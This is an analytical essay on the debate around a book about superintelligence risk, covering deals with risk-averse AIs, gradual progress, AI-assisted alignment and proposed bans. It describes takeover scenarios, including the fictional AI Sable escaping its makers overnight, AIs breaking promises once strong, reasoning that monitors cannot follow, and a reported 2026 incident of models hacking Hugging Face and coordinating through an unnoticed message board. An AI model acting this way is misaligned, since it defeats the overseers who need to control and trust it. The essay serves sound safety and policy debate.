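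They explain human honour as an evolutionary shortcut. A good reputation pays off only in the long run, and natural selection had difficulty producing people who kept their word only when their reputation was at stake, so people evolved a general distaste for cheating. Gradient descent is unlikely to take the same shortcut. Even humans often break their word once they become much stronger than the other side, as the supplement illustrates with European colonists who broke their treaties with Native Americans.

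The AI might also be sincere but wrong about what it will do later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans in this position to a used-car buyer who cannot tell a working car from a broken one. An honest salesman's word does not help the buyer, because a dishonest salesman would say the same thing. They think two superintelligences could make binding agreements by examining each other's minds, and MIRI has proved that simple programs can do something like this by reading each other's code. Humans cannot yet read an AI well enough to know what it will become.

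The supplement grants that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. But it compares such an AI's promise to one made at age four, which few adults would feel bound to keep.

These are strong arguments against relying on a superintelligence's word, but they have less force against the deals in *Risk-Averse AIs*. In most of those, the AI does its part first or is paid as it goes, so it is the humans who have to keep a promise. An AI that is paid daily has a reason to cooperate, even if it would not keep a promise, as long as it thinks each day that another day's pay is a better prospect than rebelling. The weakness of this arrangement is one that Bensinger pointed out about deals in general, which is that an agreement with a weak and uncertain AI will not constrain it once it is confident that it can take over.

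### Whether deals would only delay a takeover

A critic of the paper suggested in an online discussion that developers might be better off with AIs that like risk. Those AIs might attempt takeovers that were very unlikely to succeed, and a failed attempt would warn the world. Risk-averse AIs, by contrast, might do nothing, or take deals until they were strong enough to win.

Thornley replied that an AI would not attempt a takeover unless it had a real chance of success, perhaps above 1%, and that this was a large risk to take for a warning. People might also dismiss a failed attempt as one company's mistake. He thought risk-averse AIs could provide good evidence more safely. Anyone with access to such an AI could give it money, promise that nothing would happen to it whatever it did, and tell it to donate the money to a particular charity. If it spent the money on something else, they would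 know it was misaligned. The critic still expected people to take a failed takeover more seriously, but agreed that risk-averse AIs would probably be better overall if developers could choose. He mainly doubted whether the caution would carry over to a badly misaligned AI.

Another critic, Alex Mallen, worried that if humans are in effect bribing an AI, they can only get work as good as they can measure. This is a particular problem for alignment research, where a bad plan may look sound. The paper's main answer is that humans could promise a bonus for alignment research, to be paid once they can judge it. For the timid AI in its main example, about $633 after five years would be enough. Thornley added that paying only if humanity survived and approved of the work would give the AI a reason to make both more likely.

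That could work for an AI that expects humans to become good judges of alignment research and still be able to pay. The AI would also have to think this more likely than getting away with bad work or winning a rebellion that the bad work made possible. Mallen preferred to keep trying to give AIs good goals, with risk aversion as a fallback. Thornley said this was his view too.

The deals might well delay a takeover, as the critics say, but the paper defends the delay as worth having because humans could use the time to get research and evidence. How much good that would do depends on how long AIs are useful but not yet sure of winning.

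## Whether gradual progress gives enough time, and whether to stop

Deals with AIs can only help while AIs are useful but not yet sure of winning, and MacAskill thinks the book skips this period. He expects that people will have time between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence to study systems much like the first dangerous ones, and to have vast numbers of AIs work on aligning their successors. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares overlook this because they tacitly assume a sudden jump between the two levels.

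### The chain from one AI to the next

MacAskill thinks it is a mistake to ask whether humans can align a strong superintelligence, because he does not expect them to have to do it alone. He would ask a series of easier questions about AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as humans) and the systems on either side of it:

1. Can humans align or control an AI slightly weaker than AGI?
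2. Can humans and that AI together align or control AGI?
3. Can humans and both of those AIs align one slightly stronger than AGI?

The series continues up to superintelligence. Controlling an AI means preventing it from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned, so people could use the early AIs without fully trusting them.

MacAskill expects progress to accelerate in an intelligence explosion, in which AIs do the research that improves AI, and he considers this the key challenge. His best guess is that once AI research is fully automated, one year will bring three to five years of progress at the 2025 rate. He puts the chance of a much larger explosion at 10% to 20%, and says he could change his mind completely.

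Even his best guess leaves little time for each step. If a company would normally produce a substantially better model every four months, three to five years of progress is nine to fifteen models. If that progress happened in one year, a new model would arrive every three and a half to six weeks. If each model had an independent 95% chance of being aligned and nobody could repair a failure, the chance that all of them were aligned would be 63% for nine models and 46% for fifteen. Those assumptions are pessimistic, since developers can repair many failures and a method that works on one model will often work on the next. But repairs take time, and keeping the whole series aligned depends on developers stopping to make them.

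### Whether the book needs a jump

The second part of the book is a story about an AI called Sable. Its makers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight. During that run it works out how to escape their control, and it eventually takes over the world. Bensinger says this is a story of gradual progress, because AI stalls at around human level and never sets off an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and Soares based the overnight run on OpenAI's model o3, which had recently done much better than earlier models on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI.

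Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for *Asterisk* magazine, conceded that she had been wrong to say it depends on a runaway explosion. She still thought it needed a radical break between Sable and earlier AIs, since Sable gains abilities overnight that no previous model had. Habryka replied that she had misread parts of the story. Its earlier models had already thought about avoiding retraining, and Sable's designers had given it three technical improvements, which he compared to the changes between real generations of OpenAI models. He thought reality would probably be somewhat smoother than the story, but not by enough to make the story absurd.

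Habryka was right about those details, but Collier had a better objection. Yudkowsky and Soares describe safety measures as "clever tricks" and an AI's abilities as deep, which already implies that the abilities will win. Collier called this "just a decision about how to use adjectives" and asked how anyone could tell a deep solution from a shallow one. Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario depends on a point at which lessons from earlier models stop working. That could happen without a jump in ability, and one commenter suggested that an update might scramble an AI's reasoning so that its monitors could no longer follow it.

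Research from MacAskill's organisation makes Sable's night look less far-fetched than it did in 2025. In November 2026, James Tillman discussed "compute extrapolation" in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*. The answers of the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, apparently stopped improving once their reasoning was about as long as the longest in their training. Tillman thinks companies have since learned, at least in some fields, to build models that keep improving far beyond that point. A model trained on problems that took up to 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning might keep improving with a million or a billion.

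Ability might then rise quite smoothly with the amount of thinking, but people would still see a jump when somebody paid for a thousand times more of it. Tillman warns that this makes it much harder to rule out dangerous abilities by testing. Developers could therefore be surprised by how capable their systems already are, even if MacAskill is right that progress is gradual.

### The general and his soldiers

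Bensinger thinks that even gradual progress would not help much. He illustrates the problem of the first critical try with someone who says their general can never stage a coup because they give him only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but it still eventually becomes large enough for a coup to succeed, and tests done before then are poor evidence of how the general will behave afterward.

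Reading the general's mind would help only partly. If his employers saw him wondering whether a coup would succeed yet, they could alter his mind until he stopped, but they would be doing so while he was weak, and the alteration would have to keep working once he was strong. Bensinger thinks this shift from weak to strong is worse for an AI, because the AI itself will probably have changed along with its opportunities.

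In his review, MacAskill called it misguided to conclude that a gradual approach has little or no value. He quoted Christiano, who summarized Yudkowsky's view as the claim that experiments before the critical try teach people nothing about alignment. Bensinger and others at MIRI say the view is that such experiments will not teach people *enough*. This claim is more plausible but harder to prove, because proving it requires estimating how much people will learn and how much they need to know.

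The analogy also makes the moment of danger look more clear-cut than it may be. Collier argued that there is no single level of intelligence at which an AI becomes able to take over the world. She expects a wide range of levels at which AIs surpass human experts but still cannot take over alone, partly because some steps, such as making biological weapons, may need slow real-world experiments. What happens in that range would depend on how people and other AIs respond. In Bensinger's terms, the employers could be hiring other generals too. Max Harms thinks several equally strong AIs would make things worse, because competing companies would have less room to be careful.

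The two sides also disagree about how long AI will stay in this range. *The Problem*, by Bensinger and colleagues, points out that in Go, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest in one year. General AI has taken longer. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Yudkowsky was quite wrong to expect AI to pass rapidly from the level of a "village idiot" to that of Einstein, and that AIs in between might help people survive. Mowshowitz expects this period to last years, rather than the decades others had imagined, but agrees that even months could do a lot of good if people used them well.

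An incident in the summer of 2026 showed what such a window can be like. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI discovered only afterwards that models in training had access to what was in effect a shared message board. People got a serious warning from AIs that could not take over the world, which is what MacAskill expects gradual progress to provide. But OpenAI had missed the message board for months, and overseers would have less time to notice such things during an intelligence explosion.

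### Whether AIs can do the alignment research

MacAskill's chain depends on AIs being good at alignment research before they are too dangerous to use for it. Bensinger, passing on a MIRI colleague's view mixed with his own, expects humans and AIs below superhuman level to make "basically" no progress on alignment if companies race ahead. He thinks alignment needs a new understanding of how intelligence works, which would take a lot of intelligence to find. He expects slightly superhuman AIs to admit that they are stumped, visibly fail to make progress, be confidently wrong, or work against the people they are supposed to help. He also thinks an AI that isn't smart enough to notice that its goals conflict with ours probably isn't smart enough to do the research.

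Bensinger's argument assumes that noticing such a conflict and doing useful alignment research take about the same level of intelligence. AIs have very uneven abilities, so one might be excellent at designing experiments and poor at scheming. It might also notice the conflict and still do useful work under close supervision. Bensinger has identified a real danger, but his argument does not rule out a period in which AIs can do useful alignment research.

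MacAskill asked Bensinger how anyone could be so confident that alignment work will stay insufficient, and the same question applies here. To support the book's conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that a global moratorium would change the risk much, but that the work of near-human AIs and the extra time that control measures or deals might provide would not, even on average. One commenter asked instead why anyone should be confident that the work *would* be enough. That is a good question for someone who wants to race ahead, but MacAskill had not said it would be.

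Harms, of MIRI, gives him some support on this point. In an exchange with Collier, Harms agreed that the book does not show that superintelligence is certain to kill everyone, and said it is not easy to know what state alignment science will be in when someone first builds it. Shlegeris made a related complaint in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He has a lot of sympathy for the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with techniques like today's, but he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares often shift from this claim to the one in their title, which is not limited to such techniques.

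Since then, AIs have become much better at research. In the summer of 2026 Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that AIs were already doing part of the software engineering at leading American companies, and that several of these companies were close to fully automating AI research. By then, models could prove open mathematical conjectures and carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. Hammond added that METR, which measures AI abilities, could not evaluate how well models work on their own beyond 13 hours.

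If Hammond is right, companies will have a lot of AI labour before they have superintelligence, as MacAskill predicted. But Hammond warned that the same automation removes the delay between models that existed while people did most of the work. That delay gave researchers time to study what they had built and develop new alignment techniques. He thought AI was already improving faster than people could adapt, and MacAskill's chain of models depends on having time between one model and the next.

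Hammond's examples do not include alignment research, which may be harder to automate. Tillman expects extra thinking time to help most where a model can easily recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics and hacking. If MIRI is right that shallow patches look like solutions, a model doing alignment research could easily mistake a bad step for a good one. AI could then speed up capabilities research more than safety research, and the chain would break even if every AI in it were a capable researcher.

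Bensinger also asked what result would persuade people that AI help with alignment was not working, and how long governments would then have to react. MacAskill did not name such a result in his reply. Without one, people could keep hoping that the next model will solve alignment.

### The case against a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty under which governments would monitor computing power, outlaw research that makes AI more capable, and destroy illegal data centres if necessary.

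MacAskill gave the example of a harmful halt that stops only the leading companies. Others would catch up, and if development then resumed before anyone had solved alignment, more companies would be in the race. One commenter pointed out that nobody would catch up under a ban that stopped everyone. MacAskill's objection therefore applies to a leaky or partial ban, the kind governments are most likely to produce.

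How much someone should worry about a ban backfiring depends on how likely they think disaster is without one. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* argues that anyone who puts the chance of disaster between 10% and 90% should definitely worry about it. A botched ban can add at most five percentage points to a 95% risk, while a ban can remove at most five points from a 5% risk and could add many more. So MacAskill and MIRI could agree on all of a ban's possible effects and still disagree about whether to try it.

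MacAskill's complaint that calling for a ban distracts from better ideas came partly from experience. He had tried to persuade someone to fund AI safety who was rich enough to double philanthropic spending on it. This person took the risk of AI takeover very seriously, but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered stupid because it would never happen. MacAskill guessed that an article Yudkowsky had written for *Time* was largely responsible. He also feared that demanding a decades-long ban would lead some people to give up and others to accept a dangerous concentration of AI development in a few hands. Overall, he was agnostic about whether Yudkowsky and Soares were doing good by spreading their message.

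Bensinger replied that calling a new proposal unlikely can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, since many ideas look politically hopeless before suddenly becoming plausible. He doubted that campaigning for regulation takes much away from other safety work. He also suggested that people who would support a halt only under certain conditions should say so loudly and name those conditions so that others could judge whether they are met.

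MacAskill's strategy is to do everything that helps a bit, including building the means to slow an intelligence explosion. He also suggested banning only certain kinds of AI, such as those that are trained on long tasks or act very independently. Mowshowitz said such piecemeal bans do not work technically. Another critic thought that permitted AIs that were close substitutes for the banned ones would have most of the same dangers.

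Habryka guessed that MacAskill meant to reject only a crude and immediate global ban, such as one that limits everybody to eight advanced chips. If so, the gap is smaller. But Habryka also pointed out that the book discusses milder measures, including the monitoring of computing power that MacAskill supports, and thought MacAskill had been far too dismissive of them.

### Speeding up now to slow down later

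When he replied to Bensinger, MacAskill leaned towards thinking faster AI progress at that point was mildly good, though he said he flip-flopped on it. He had three reasons. An earlier intelligence explosion might unfold more slowly. It would also start when the world has fewer AI chips, so better software alone could not take it as far. And people would recognise the danger sooner, with more time to invest in aligning stronger AIs.

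The second reason matters most. AIs can improve software very quickly, whereas people need years to build chip factories, and governments can monitor the construction. MacAskill even thought it would have been good if researchers had known how to write human-level AI software at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name, because computer hardware would then have limited the pace of progress. One commenter objected that this would have started a slow intelligence explosion before anyone had thought about alignment.

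The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds a similar view. He recommends moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing for weeks or months before deploying it, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after researchers have a real system to study. For both philosophers, the benefit of moving quickly depends on someone being able to slow development later.

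The incidents in the summer of 2026 gave some support to MacAskill's third reason, because they did alarm people. There was less support for the second. Hammond said that recent gains had come mostly from older data centres and that companies were about to bring far more computing power online. An explosion that began then would have plenty of chips. Hammond also expected automated research to produce every day the kind of improvement that had been taking three to six months. That would be about a hundred times normal speed, compared with MacAskill's figure of three to five times.

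### How the argument about stopping changed in 2026

In February 2026, MacAskill described a way to slow AI development in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*. Experts would decide when AI had crossed a threshold defined by technical benchmarks. The United States would then pause frontier development for one month and call an international convention. This is more concrete than anything in his review, but it fits what he had told Bensinger about wanting the option to slow down. It is still far less restrictive than the ban the book proposes. At the speed he estimates for the intelligence explosion, a one-month pause would hold back as much progress as ordinarily takes three to five months.

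MacAskill's plan also needs someone to notice the threshold in time. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates the ability to restrain AI development from the ability to judge how dangerous it is, and the plan requires both. METR's difficulty in evaluating the strongest models is therefore a problem for MacAskill, as is Tillman's point about models that improve with more thinking than anyone has tested.

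Other people moved further toward slowing or stopping AI development. In October 2025, a public letter called for a ban on superintelligence until it was reliably safe (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*). In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The next month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, they wanted the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development, since no company or country could safely slow down alone.

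Many of them wanted something much milder than the book's ban. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed, said that most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further and proposed that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" to spread the approach to superintelligence over perhaps a decade, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026).

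After the Hugging Face incident, some called for an immediate halt. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued that the danger was now so great that it was rational for a company to stop even if its rivals did not, and that its stopping would make it easier for them to follow. Mowshowitz was not yet convinced, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. In September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer".

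Governments have done less, although Pachocki wanted them to make international coordination on AI a top priority. In June, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary evaluations of frontier models. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that the companies pause and said he and his colleagues would act if they did not. Neither the order nor the demand requires companies to stop building superintelligence.

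MacAskill's prediction about the ban has therefore held up so far, but Bensinger was right that opinion could change quickly. Within a year, slowing down went from a fringe demand to something leading companies said they might need. Most of the new support is for the kind of slowdown MacAskill wanted. He had not expected the book's message to help create that support, and there is little evidence on whether it did.

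An agreement among several countries to slow or stop AI development would need a way to detect cheating. Otherwise it would give laggards the chance to catch up that MacAskill warned about. The philosopher Toby Ord, interviewed in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, thinks people give up on detecting cheating too easily. He suggests chips that report their location, physical inspections, and matched cuts in computing power. The same tools could enforce a one-month pause or a much longer ban, and Ord would prefer a moratorium to a pause.
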